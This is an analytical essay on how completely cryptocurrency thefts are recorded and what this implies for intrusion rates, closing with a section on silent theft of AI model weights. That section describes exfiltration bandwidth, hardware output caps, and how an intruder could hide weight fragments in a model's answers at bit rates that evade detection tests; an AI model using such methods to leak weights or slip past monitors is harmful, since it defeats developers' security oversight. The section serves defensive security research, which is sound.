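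The movement of coins after a theft can be misleading evidence of who stole them. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. People who think they are watching North Korea move the coins may be watching the launderers. If two unrelated groups of thieves hired the same launderers, their coins could end up in the same wallets. Mixed funds are therefore better evidence of a shared laundering network than of a shared thief. Evidence from the attack itself, such as how the thieves gained control of the signing system, is less affected by this problem.

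Tracing also gets harder quickly. Within days of the theft, Elliptic, another tracing firm, had counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. The FBI's list had 628 addresses, equal to about 5% of the number of wallets Elliptic counted. An exchange that checked incoming coins only against that list could easily have accepted stolen ones.

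Calculating a base rate doesn't require knowing who committed each theft. The Binance theft adds one event to the count whether or not the thieves worked for North Korea. Attribution matters when an analyst wants a separate rate for state-backed groups, perhaps because those groups are the most likely to attack some other target. A wrong attribution then moves a theft from one group's count to another's without changing the total.

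### Timing 255 hacks

The Binance theft is an extreme case, since few thefts have so many people watching. Global Ledger's study covers 255 hacks from 2025, with combined losses of $4.04 billion. Its list is broader than the TRM series, which has 147 hacks for the same year.

For each hack, Global Ledger compared several times, including when the hack happened (the "incident"), when the thief sent the stolen coins on from the wallet that first received them (the "first move"), and when the hack became public (the "report"). It traced the coins with its own database of labelled addresses, then checked the results against victims' statements, media coverage and security research. The time of the hack is unusually easy to establish because every on-chain transfer belongs to a block with a timestamp. By contrast, an investigator trying to date a spy's entry into a company's network may have to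 reconstruct it from incomplete logs.

On average, the public report came about 1.5 days after the hack. The fastest took four seconds, so it was presumably an automated alert. In the first half of the year, the fastest report had taken about five minutes.

A few slow cases may account for much of the 1.5-day average delay. Among 255 hacks, a single one that stayed secret for six months would add 0.7 days, nearly half of that average. Most of the hacks may well have become public in less than 1.5 days.

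In about 76% of hacks, the thieves had moved the coins on from the first wallet before the public heard of the theft. The share rose from 68% in the first half of 2025 (81 of 119 hacks) to 85% in the second (115 of 136). In about 50 of the 255 hacks, all the stolen funds had already reached services such as exchanges or mixers, which pool many people's coins and so hide where each came from. For those victims, even a report within a day or two came too late to stop the laundering.

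Global Ledger also found that the average gap between the first move of the stolen funds and the public report fell from about 23 hours in the first half of the year to 11 in the second, which it attributes to faster reporting. Part of the change may have come from thieves waiting longer to move the funds, since the average time from hack to first move rose from 15 hours to nearly 19.

The 1.5-day average is hard to apply to break-ins at companies because it mostly reflects attacks on programs that hold coins on a blockchain, where outsiders can often inspect both the program and the attack. These attacks made up about 64% of the hacks, while only 13% involved stolen private keys. Another 5% were "rug pulls", in which a project's promoters run off with investors' money, so no outsider broke in. Delays may differ considerably between these groups.

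The study can only time hacks that became known, and Global Ledger acknowledges that some victims never disclose theirs. A theft that is still secret has no report date, so it can't lengthen the average. Mandiant's dwell times likewise leave out intrusions that haven't been discovered.

Long delays are also underrepresented among thefts that eventually become public, because Global Ledger analysed each half of the year using the disclosures available within that period. If hacks are spread evenly over a 180-day window, one that takes 90 days to become public must have happened in the first 90 days to be included, so it has a 50% chance. A hack that takes 150 days has a 17% chance, and one that takes seven months has none.

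## How complete the record of thefts is

Some thefts stay hidden for much longer than seven months. In December 2020 someone emptied most of the wallets of LuBian, a Chinese mining pool (a service that lets bitcoin miners combine their computing power and share the rewards). The public learned of it in August 2025. The transfers had been on the ledger all along, but someone still had to know or work out that the owner hadn't agreed to them, and make that public.

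### LuBian, 2020

LuBian, a Bitcoin mining pool that had controlled almost 6% of the network's computing power in May 2020, lost over 90% of its bitcoin to theft on 28 December 2020. Arkham (2025), a company that sells blockchain analysis, published the first account of the theft on 2 August 2025. It puts the loss at 127,426 bitcoin, worth $3.5 billion at the time, which is more than TRM's total for all hacks in 2025.

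LuBian evidently noticed the theft within three days, because on 31 December it moved its remaining coins to new wallets. It also sent 1,516 small transactions to the thief's addresses, with messages asking for the coins back. Anyone could have read those messages on the ledger, but nobody disclosed the theft for more than four and a half years, and the disclosure came from someone other than LuBian.

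Most of the pressures that led Binance to disclose its theft were absent in this case. US prosecutors say that the coins belonged to Chen Zhi, a businessman they accuse of running scam compounds in Cambodia, and that he personally kept the keys to the 25 wallets. Chen denies the charges. If the prosecutors are right, no depositors were waiting to withdraw the coins, and Chen had good reason to avoid the police. Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) cites Elliptic's finding that the coins did not move until June 2024, so there was no rush of sales to attract attention.

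According to crypto.news, in August 2023 a group known as Milk Sad described weaknesses in addresses that LuBian had used. The following April, the group said that a gaming computer could guess the private keys within days, but Arkham was the first to report a theft.

The LuBian case may not have been a theft. In October 2025 the US government revealed that it held the coins, without explaining how it got them. A Chinese state agency blames a hacking operation led by the United States, and Chen's representatives say in court filings that someone hacked LuBian. TRM's Ari Redbord told Bloomberg that it was still unclear whether this was a hack, an internal theft or a government operation. CryptoSlate's *No credible evidence US government hacked Chinese Bitcoin wallets* adds the possibility that Chen's network was moving its own coins. If so, the trackers who left LuBian off their lists before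 2025 were correct, though only by chance.

### Mt. Gox, 2011–2014

Mt. Gox, based in Tokyo, was the world's largest bitcoin exchange in 2011. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 28 February 2014, and its chief executive, Mark Karpelès, said 850,000 bitcoins were unaccounted for (Kageyama, *Tokyo bitcoin exchange files for bankruptcy*, 2014). The company later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Thieves had taken most of the rest, starting in September 2011.

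According to *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017) by WizSec, a group of independent investigators, the thieves copied the file that held the hot wallet's private keys. Mt. Gox kept using its own copy, so the thieves could take the coins already in the wallet and any that customers later sent to the same addresses. They had taken about 630,000 bitcoin by mid-2013, when the thefts almost stopped. The US Department of Justice's *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another* reports that at least 647,000 bitcoin were stolen, over a period that runs to May 2014.

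Mt. Gox seems not to have compared the coins it held with the coins it owed its customers. *The missing MtGox bitcoins* (Nilsson, 2015) describes staff refilling the hot wallet by hand from paper cold wallets whenever it ran low, with no continuous monitoring of the cold wallets. They may have spent two years refilling a wallet that thieves were draining. The stolen wallet file also included a queue of keys for future addresses, which the company's copy and the thieves' copy both used, so Mt. Gox's systems mistook some of the thieves' transactions for deposits and credited users with about 40,000 bitcoin. Most of those users quickly withdrew the money instead of reporting the error.

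Outsiders couldn't see the theft either, since an exchange routinely sends coins to strangers. To find it, Nilsson needed leaked company records. He used the logged deposits and withdrawals to calculate how many bitcoins Mt. Gox should have held. He then matched the log entries to transactions on the ledger, which revealed many of the exchange's addresses. To find more, he looked for addresses that paid out coins in the same transactions as the known ones, which suggests a common owner. The final list had over 2 million addresses, and their combined balance showed how many coins Mt. Gox actually had. The shortfall was small in August 2011 but had grown to several hundred thousand bitcoins by the end of that year. By mid-2013 the exchange had almost no spendable bitcoin left.

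An earlier theft from Mt. Gox stayed secret even though the exchange's managers knew about it. On 1 March 2011 hackers copied a previous hot wallet file and took about 80,000 bitcoin. The exchange's founder, Jed McCaleb, told Karpelès two days later. WizSec's *The 80,000 stolen MtGox bitcoins* (2020) traces the first public mention to emails from Karpelès's criminal trial, which journalists published in 2016. Using the leaked records, WizSec found only one transaction on the ledger that fits the theft. It took almost exactly what the hot wallet held and matched no logged withdrawal.

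### Ronin, 2022

Ronin is the network behind the video game *Axie Infinity*. Its bridge held users' ether and USDC and paid them out once five of nine validators, the computers that approved transfers, had signed. On 23 March 2022 an attacker who controlled five validators took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the company discovered the theft only six days later, on 29 March, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported the loss the same day, at about $615 million.

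Ronin was willing to disclose its theft as soon as it knew, but it took six days to notice because nobody was watching the balance. Large services may now watch their balances more closely. CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), on thefts by North Korea (the DPRK), compares Ronin's six days with "minutes" for Bybit in 2025 and 12 minutes for Drift Protocol, a trading service that lost about $285 million in April 2026. Three cases are too few to establish a trend. A six-day delay hardly affects an annual rate, since at worst it moves a theft in late December into the next year's count.

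### Four counts for 2025

Trackers' counts for 2025 are too far apart for all of them to be nearly complete lists of the same thing. TRM counted 147 hacks, while CertiK, which sells security audits, counted 656 "security incidents". Chainalysis puts the year's losses at more than $3.4 billion, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. Fortune (2025) reported that Chainalysis also counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets, roughly three times as many as in 2022.

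| Tracker | Cases in 2025 | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 147 | $2.87 billion |
| Global Ledger | 255 | $4.04 billion |
| CertiK | 656 | $3.4 billion |
| Chainalysis | 158,000 from personal wallets | over $3.4 billion in all |

Excluding thefts from personal wallets, the highest count of thefts is 4.5 times the lowest, but the highest total stolen is 1.4 times the lowest. The totals are closer because a few thefts account for most of the money. In Chainalysis's data, three hacks made up more than two thirds of the year's losses. A tracker that recorded only those three would still have found most of the stolen money, so similar totals are weak evidence that two lists are complete.

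The counts probably differ partly because some trackers leave out small thefts that others include. TRM's cases average about $20 million and CertiK's about $5 million, as you would expect if TRM leaves out many small ones.

But a size threshold can't explain why Global Ledger counted more stolen money than CertiK in fewer than half as many cases, because leaving out small thefts can only lower a total. The two companies must also disagree about what counts as a theft or how much the coins were worth, or each must have missed cases that the other found.

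Some theft counts include cases that need not involve breaking into a computer. CertiK's North Korean cases include a $1.1 million rug pull by an IT worker at the cryptocurrency project Solareum, and Chainalysis's personal-wallet thefts include "wrench attacks", in which criminals threaten or injure the owner. An analyst who wants a rate of successful intrusions should remove both.

Trackers also have to decide where one theft ends and the next begins. Mt. Gox had at least four thefts in 2011, and the thieves behind the largest moved the coins out over about two years, often a few hundred at a time. The exchange could count as one case by victim, at least four by intrusion, and probably over a thousand by transfer.

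### Counting North Korean thefts

Counts of thefts by North Korea alone also differ widely. TRM Labs counts 100 incidents since 2017, including the Binance theft. CertiK gives 263 between 2016 and early 2026, and credits the number to Taylor Monahan, the researcher who alerted Tether during the Binance theft and who keeps her own list. CertiK's accompanying figure of $6.75 billion may not come from that list, since The Record reports the same cumulative total from Chainalysis. Monahan's count stops several months before TRM's, so the gap over the same period would be larger than 163.

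CertiK attributes the difference to hundreds of thefts from individuals, company founders and small projects that most published counts leave out. The amounts stolen support this explanation. In TRM's data, five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that North Korea has stolen. *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in crypto* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that Elliptic had counted more than 30 North Korean hacks in 2025 by 7 October, worth over $2 billion. CertiK counts 79 for the whole year, worth $2.06 billion. The additional cases added very little money, so most of them must have been small.

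Victims often don't report small thefts. The pseudonymous investigator zachxbt traced 25 thefts that he links to North Korea between 2020 and 2023. In one of them, the Canadian exchange CoinBerry lost $370,000 from its hot wallets and stopped withdrawals for more than 12 hours, but never publicly reported the theft. Its customers must have noticed the pause, but it could have had many other causes.

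When a victim doesn't report a theft, an investigator has to infer it from the transfers. zachxbt concluded that thieves took about $2 million from several individuals in August and September 2021. The coins were linked on the ledger to known hacks, the new holder immediately sold them for ether, and the owners' wallets then became inactive. The link to known hacks is the strongest evidence, because the other two patterns would also appear if an owner sold everything and abandoned the wallet.

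Observers can also mistake a theft for a sale. When thieves took about $24 million from the trading firm mgnr.io in October 2021, a blogger saw the firm's wallets selling coins and blamed the firm itself.

People who agree that a theft happened may still disagree about who did it. Protos' *CHART* (2025) describes a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of UN member states that tracks North Korea's evasion of sanctions. Monahan disputed the team's attribution of four thefts to North Korea. She also said the team had blamed North Korea for the wrong one of two thefts from the exchange BtcTurk. By her account, hackers tied to Russia carried out the 2024 theft and North Korea carried out the 2025 theft.

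Attribution can also take years. In 2023, US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Russians over the Mt. Gox theft, nearly 12 years after it began. Until someone attributes a theft to a group, it can count towards the total but not towards any group's share. A recent count for one group is therefore probably less complete than the count of all thefts, and more likely to change.

### Measuring one theft

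Trackers agree much more closely on the size of a single large theft. TRM Labs puts the Binance theft at $6.36 billion and Chainalysis puts it at $6.4 billion, which may be the same figure rounded. Once both companies knew which wallets the thieves had emptied, they could add up the same public transfers.

The remaining differences often come from the prices used. SiliconANGLE and CertiK give identical numbers of coins for the Ronin theft, but value them at about $615 million and $625 million. Prices matter far more when a theft is reported late. LuBian's missing bitcoins were worth $3.5 billion in December 2020 and about $14.5 billion when Arkham reported them. A list that used the later price would overstate the 2020 loss about fourfold.

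This agreement shows that trackers can measure a theft accurately once they know about it, but it doesn't show how many thefts they miss. Two companies can both read the ledger correctly and still miss the same theft, as they apparently did with LuBian until 2025.

### Frauds that look like hacks

The record can also include thefts that weren't intrusions. A manager who has the private keys can take customers' coins and blame a hacker, and the transfers will look the same as in a real hack.

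Many people suspected insider theft at Mt. Gox. Bitcoinist describes a report in which Tokyo police sources attributed only 7,000 of the 650,000 missing bitcoins to a cyberattack. Later evidence pointed to a hack, and the security firm Sophos called the 2023 US charges a partial exoneration of Karpelès. In at least five later hacks of major exchanges, according to CertiK, investigators at first wrongly suspected insiders because the attackers knew so much about the company.

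Suppose that a share *f* of the recorded cases are false. The estimate of the true number of thefts then becomes

true thefts = recorded cases × (1 − *f*) / *q*.

If TRM recorded 90% of the real thefts in 2025, and 5% of its 147 cases were not real thefts (both percentages are invented), the true number would be about 155. If 10% of its cases were not real thefts, the two errors would cancel out and 147 would be correct. An analyst who corrects only for missing cases will overestimate the rate of thefts, although the error is probably small for large hacks.

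### Where *q* is close to 1

Trackers say their lists are incomplete. Elliptic warned that the true North Korean total may be higher than its estimate, and CertiK expects to revise its figures as new incidents come to light. The effect on a base rate depends on which kinds of thefts are missing.

Unrecorded cases are probably rare among recent large thefts from major exchanges, bridges and other services that hold customers' coins in wallets outsiders can identify. If such a service loses more than it can replace, customers will eventually be unable to withdraw, even if nobody is watching the ledger. Ronin discovered its theft this way after six days. Mt. Gox also had a string of withdrawal problems before it collapsed, but this took nearly two and a half years, partly because new deposits kept arriving. Professional trackers now watch the big wallets, so a loss on that scale would be much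 harder to miss today. For this class, *q* is probably close to 1.

A theft's large size doesn't guarantee that it will be recorded. LuBian, if it was a theft, was the largest anyone had identified until the Binance theft in October 2026, yet no tracker reported it for more than four years. A private company or a wealthy individual with no customers can lose a fortune and tell nobody. For these owners, and for small thefts in general, *q* could be well below 1, and nobody can say by how much. Chainalysis's count of 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025 includes only those it could identify.

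These gaps may shrink with time, because old transfers stay on the ledger and somebody may later learn whose coins they were. For now, an analyst can limit undercounting by including only large thefts from exchanges and similar services, perhaps those above $10 million. To get a rate, the analyst would divide the number of these thefts by the number of years in which such services held at least that much, so that both figures cover the same targets.

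## Why the ledger records thefts and not intrusions

Even a complete list of thefts from exchanges would contain only the attacks that worked. The group that robbed Binance had been inside the company's systems for weeks before it moved any coins. If it had given up in mid-October, the ledger would contain no record of the intrusion.

A theft that starts with a break-in involves four events, and only the last, the transfer of coins, has to appear on the ledger. First, the attacker makes an attempt, for instance by contacting an employee under a false name. If the attempt works, the attacker gains access to one of the company's computers, which is the intrusion. Few of those computers can send coins, so the attacker must then obtain a private key or gain control over the people or machines that sign transactions. Only then can the attacker transfer the coins. Each of the first three events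 can happen without the next, so an intrusion can occur without appearing on the ledger.

### From June to October at Binance

Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers first compromised the computer of an engineer on the wallet team in June. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were. In September they got into a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and on 29 October they used stolen credentials to make Binance's own signing service send out coins.

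So the attackers had access for about eight weeks, but gained the ability to move coins at most nine days before they used it. They don't seem to have needed a private key. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, reports that Binance's initial investigation found no evidence that one had leaked.

A CertiK analyst quoted in *바이낸스, 핫월렛 안전장치 질문에 침묵…경쟁 거래소는 콜드월렛 비율 공개했다* (채, 2026) points out that an exchange's published reserves show where its coins are but not how it approves withdrawals. The ledger has the same limitation, so a wallet looks the same to outsiders the day before an intruder gains control of it as the day after.

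The June intrusion can be counted in two ways. If each compromised computer counts as a separate intrusion, Binance had one that failed and one that led to a theft. Binance instead counts a single attack that succeeded on the second try because the attackers kept what they had learned from the first. That view rests on the company's own investigation, and EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) treats the June activity as a separate finding.

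### How long the intruders had access

In November 2026 the Security Alliance (SEAL), the non-profit whose researcher alerted Tether during the Binance theft, published a profile of TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI blames for that theft. The profile includes estimates of how long the intruders had access before stealing anything.

| Victim of the intrusion | Estimated access before the theft | Amount stolen |
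|---|---|---|
| Binance | 8 weeks | $6.3 billion |
| Bitget | 6 weeks | $388 million |
| LayerZero | 6 weeks | $293 million, from Kelp DAO |
| AFX | 3 weeks | $24 million |

SEAL's summary of the profile gives no method for these estimates. They can't come from the ledger, so they presumably rest on evidence from the victims' computers or the attackers' fake companies. The victims' investigations support two of them. According to the news site The Defiant, the post-mortem published on 18 May 2026 by LayerZero, which makes software for moving tokens between blockchains, also found that the breach lasted six weeks. Binance dates the second engineer's compromise to September, which fits SEAL's eight weeks, though counting from the computer compromised in June gives between 17 and 21 weeks. But SEAL often works with victims, so it may have drawn on the same evidence as their investigations.

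The bigger thefts in the table followed longer access, but other cases don't fit that pattern. Deloitte Tohmatsu dates the first compromise in the Bybit case to 4 February 2025, only 17 days before thieves took $1.46 billion. At Radiant Capital, a lending service that lost about $50 million in October 2024, the gap was 35 days. According to an earlier warning from SEAL (2025), TraderTraitor spends days to months looking around inside a company.

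All these figures come from intrusions that ended in a theft, which is usually why anyone investigated them. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's security software didn't detect the September malware. The company began investigating after it saw large transfers leaving, and eventually dated the intrusion. An intruder who looks around for six weeks and leaves without stealing anything doesn't prompt that kind of investigation. SEAL may be right that "the intrusion was there to be found" in the Binance, Bitget and LayerZero cases, but all three intrusions were found after the thefts.

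The durations allow a rough estimate of how many future thieves are inside companies at any moment. If ten thefts a year each follow six weeks of access, the average number is 10 × 6/52, or about 1.2. Their thefts will appear on the ledger within weeks, but the ledger won't show intruders who don't steal cryptocurrency, such as spies who want documents and may stay for a year or more.

### Preparations on the ledger

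Some attackers do leave entries on the ledger before the theft. On 31 August 2025 the investment platform SwissBorg signed what looked like a routine transaction, which also gave an attacker the right to withdraw some of its coins. The attacker waited eight days, then took about $42 million. The attackers who stole from Drift in April 2026 first spent about three weeks on preparations, which included creating a worthless token and trading it with themselves to give it a price. The Bybit attackers placed programs on Ethereum three days before using them to empty the wallet.

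Anyone could have seen these entries, and someone who understood them might have prevented the thefts. But investigators recognised the entries because they knew about the thefts that followed. If the SwissBorg attacker had never withdrawn the funds, the change of rights would still be on the ledger, but outsiders would have had little reason to look at it.

### Attacks that end early

Defenders stop some attacks before they begin. By February 2025, SEAL was helping the FBI contact exchanges that TraderTraitor seemed likely to target. It advised them to find out whether employees had been in touch with suspicious recruiters and to check their computers for unfamiliar software. SEAL didn't say how many companies it had warned, and that number wouldn't equal the number of thefts prevented, because some of the companies might have avoided theft without a warning.

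Some companies stop an intruder who already has access, as Binance thought it had done in June. If the attackers had lost interest after that, the June intrusion would have been a minor incident in the company's private records. An attacker may also want only information from the first computer he breaks into, either to sell or to plan a later attack on someone else. Or he may gain the power to move coins and never use it.

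A theft that defenders interrupt during the transfer does enter the record. In March 2026 an attacker gained signing rights at Resolv, which issues a coin called USR, and created 80 million USR without permission. Resolv's monitoring detected the strange transactions, and the company began shutting down the affected programs about three hours after the first one. It later froze about 46 million USR. Trackers count the case as a theft of $25 million. If Resolv had noticed the attacker in its cloud systems the day before, the case would not be in the record, although the intrusion would have been almost the same.

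### Thefts without an intrusion

The ledger also records many thefts that involved no intrusion. In March 2023 attackers took $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending program on Ethereum, by exploiting a mistake in its code. They used transactions that anyone could have submitted and never had to break into a company's computer.

According to Deloitte Tohmatsu's summary of TRM's categories, 52 of the 147 hacks in 2025 exploited errors in code and 25 exploited flaws in a system's design. Another 45 were attacks on infrastructure, such as private keys, wallet systems and privileged accounts, and the other 25 had a different or unknown cause. Counting all 147 as intrusions could therefore overstate the number of intrusions by a factor of about three. The error would be smaller in an estimate based on losses, because the 45 infrastructure attacks accounted for 76% of the money stolen.

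Even among these, the company that lost the coins may not be the one the attackers broke into. The Bybit attackers broke into Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software. The SwissBorg attackers broke into Kiln, a service provider, and the Kelp DAO theft began at LayerZero. In a count also cited by Deloitte Tohmatsu, the security firm SlowMist found 17 thefts through third parties from January 2023 to January 2026. One intrusion at a supplier can lead to thefts from several customers or from none. The attackers at Safe set their changes to take effect only on certain transactions, such as Bybit's, so other customers of Safe lost nothing.

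These cases make it risky to treat thefts from exchanges divided by exchange firm-years as an intrusion rate. The Bybit theft was a theft from an exchange, but the intrusion was at a software supplier, so an intrusion rate should count it under software suppliers, using a separate count of their firm-years.

### One count, two success rates

The number of thefts that begin with an intrusion depends on the number of attempts and on the chance of getting through each stage:

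thefts = attempts × P(access) × P(power, given access) × P(transfer, given power).

Multiplying the last three terms gives the success rate per attempt. This table uses TRM's 45 infrastructure attacks, each assumed for simplicity to have come from a single attempt. The other numbers are invented.

| | 5% success rate | 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 90 |
| Attackers who gain access | 300 | 75 |
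| Attackers who gain the power to move coins | 90 | 60 |
| Attackers who transfer coins | 45 | 45 |

Both columns would produce the same ledger. In the first, exchanges and other firms defeat 19 out of 20 attempts, and 255 intrusions end without a theft. In the second, they defeat only half the attempts, and 30 intrusions end without a theft. Finding every theft on the ledger wouldn't help to choose between the columns, because they differ only in attacks that the ledger doesn't record.

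An insurer who only wants to know how often a typical firm loses coins doesn't have to choose between the two columns, because the number of thefts per firm-year is the same in both. That number already reflects how often attackers try and how often they succeed, so the insurer's estimate will stay accurate as long as neither rate changes much.

The distinction matters more when explaining a trend. TRM's yearly count of all hacks fell by 18% between 2023 and 2025. If attackers made the same number of attempts in both years and succeeded 5% of the time in 2023, their success rate fell to about 4.1%. If they made twice as many attempts in 2025, it fell to about 2%, and defences improved far more than one would infer from the count. If they made 18% fewer attempts, their success rate didn't change, and defences may not have improved at all.

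### Counting the attempts

Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts, which companies rarely publish. Binance is an exception. Greig reports that it had stopped 57 attempts by North Korean actors in 2026 to breach the company, compromise its employees or break into its systems. One other attempt succeeded, so the success rate was 1 in 58, or about 1.7%.

That figure depends heavily on what Binance counted. Constantin calls the 57 "suspected North Korea-linked threats", and a threat could be anything from one malicious program to a campaign lasting months. If the 57 belonged to only five campaigns, the success rate per campaign would be 1 / 6, or about 17%. If Binance missed another 57 attempts, perhaps because employees ignored the messages without reporting them, the rate per attempt would be 1 / 115, or about 0.9%. The count also leaves out attackers with no suspected link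 to North Korea. And a company that has just lost $6.3 billion has a reason to report a high count, since blocking more attacks makes its defences look better.

Reports to an emergency service wouldn't fill the gap. SEAL triaged between 73 and 99 incidents in each of four weeks in October and November 2026. It publishes losses by type of threat alongside these totals, so at least some of the incidents were completed thefts. And a company that easily blocks an attack has no need to ask for help.

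Even a perfect count from Binance would describe a company that drew attention because thieves had succeeded there. An exchange that blocked every attempt would probably have no reason to publish its count. Suppose that 20 exchanges each faced 58 attempts in a year and only one attempt succeeded across all of them. The overall success rate would be 1 in 1,160, or less than 0.1%, but an analyst who saw figures only from the exchange that lost coins would estimate 1 in 58, or 1.7%. A usable rate would require counts from all 20 exchanges, based on the same definition of an attempt.

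## Why copied model weights may never be missed

Binance began investigating its intruders because it saw coins leaving its wallets. A developer may never get a similar warning sign when someone copies a model's weights. As the trade news site SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original, then misuse them without anyone knowing.

### Taking and copying

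A coin can be at only one address at a time, so a thief can't gain it without the owner losing it. But in silent copying, the thief copies a file while the owner keeps the original and sees no change in it.

Most of the reasons that on-chain thefts are discovered don't apply when an intruder copies model weights and keeps quiet about it. An exchange can compare the coins it holds with the coins it owes and find a shortfall, but a developer that checks its model files after they are copied will find them all still there. No public ledger records the copying of a file, so outsiders have nothing like a blockchain to monitor. The copying leaves, at most, some entries in the developer's own logs, which the intruder may be able to delete.

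The developer also has less reason to announce the theft. Binance's customers wanted their coins back, but an AI company's customers still have the service they paid for. Quick warnings helped Binance because Tether and Circle could freeze stolen stablecoins, while nobody can freeze a copied file. A developer might warn other AI companies about the attackers, but it could do that privately. Silent copying therefore tends to lower both the chance of discovery, *d*, and the chance of disclosure, *r*.

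### The copied private key

Like model weights, a private key is data that a thief can copy silently. When thieves copied Mt. Gox's wallet file in 2011, the exchange kept its own copy and went on using it. Until the thieves moved some coins, the theft did not change the exchange's balance or leave any trace on the ledger.

Stolen keys can go unused for a long time. In 2022 intruders copied encrypted backups of customers' password vaults from LastPass, an online password manager. Some vaults held cryptocurrency keys. In a 2025 court filing, US investigators linked the theft of about $150 million from one victim in January 2024 to keys from one of the stolen vaults. LastPass had warned its customers of the intrusion by the end of 2022, but the ledger did not show which owners' keys had leaked.

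Copying a cryptocurrency key leaves no public trace, but the thief can't spend the coins without making a public transfer. Someone who copies model weights can run the model on private computers for years, and neither the copying nor the use appears in any public record. An intelligence service could use the model to write malicious software or analyse documents, and a company could use it for research.

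If the owner of a copied key suspects a leak in time, he can also make the stolen key worthless by moving the coins to a new address. A developer has no such remedy, because a stolen model keeps working even after the developer replaces it with a better one. The stolen copy does lose value as newer models overtake it, but it becomes no easier for the developer to find. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that if a leak takes months or years, the thief may end up with a model that is no longer worth having.

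### Getting a terabyte out

The best opportunity to notice a theft of weights may be while the data is leaving, because there is so much of it. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. That is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 100 megabits a second the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. At 10 gigabits a second, it takes just over 13 minutes.

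RAND's 2024 study on securing weights assumed that the size of frontier models would make theft easier to monitor or prevent, but it also advised developers to plan for a thief who takes less than the whole file. Models can still perform decently with only four bits per parameter, which would cut the terabyte to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist partly of "experts", sections that handle different inputs, and RAND thought even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit version is 125 gigabytes, which would take less than three hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second.

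Whether anyone notices the transfer also depends on how much data normally leaves a data centre. Rinberg and colleagues say that companies serving models often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. An extra terabyte in one day should stand out, but spread over a month it would add only about 33 gigabytes a day.

RAND recommended automated alarms for sudden increases in outgoing data, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. For stronger protection, it suggested hardware that physically limits how much data can leave, perhaps to 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take 20 years, and stealing the 125-gigabyte version would take two and a half. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would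 fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft requirements would keep weights in isolated enclaves with a hardware cap on outgoing data. The cap is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", provided that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclaves.

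A cap like this prevents thefts rather than revealing them. It may greatly reduce the number that succeed through the network, but it doesn't raise *d* for a thief who gets the weights out another way. The draft requires developers to use encrypted physical media for transfers above the cap, so someone also has to guard the disks.

RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve Security Level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes Level 5 facilities that developers could build now with proven technology, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they wouldn't generally replace the data centres that serve ordinary customers.

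### Checking what the model sends

A public AI service can't close its outgoing connections, because it has to send answers to its users. An intruder who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by rerunning some of the requests on a separate, trusted system.

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value called a seed. With the same model, request and seed, the trusted system should produce almost the same answer. Small differences in computer arithmetic cause occasional mismatches, so the researchers measured how much variation to expect. Hidden data would have to fit within that variation or risk triggering an alarm.

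In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount of information an attacker could get out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. By the paper's estimate, this would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from a busy service from about one day to more than 200. If the thief needed only the 125-gigabyte version, 200 days would shrink to 25. The check also covers only data hidden in the model's answers, so it wouldn't detect someone who stole a backup or broke into the computers where researchers develop the model.

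A system that checks every answer has many chances to raise a false alarm, and staff may start to ignore its alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught simulated attackers who didn't know the seed. Some who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for at least 250 answers.

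An attacker sending 0.03 bits per token could leak a 256-bit bitcoin private key in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. A terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. Weights are therefore harder to smuggle out than keys, although they are easier to use secretly afterwards.

### Logs, decoys and people

Even RAND's most basic security level includes a log of which accounts accessed the weights and when. The next level adds logs that nobody can edit and regular searches of the company's network for stray copies. RAND also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server no employee has reason to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. Many of its experts thought honeypots were ineffective.

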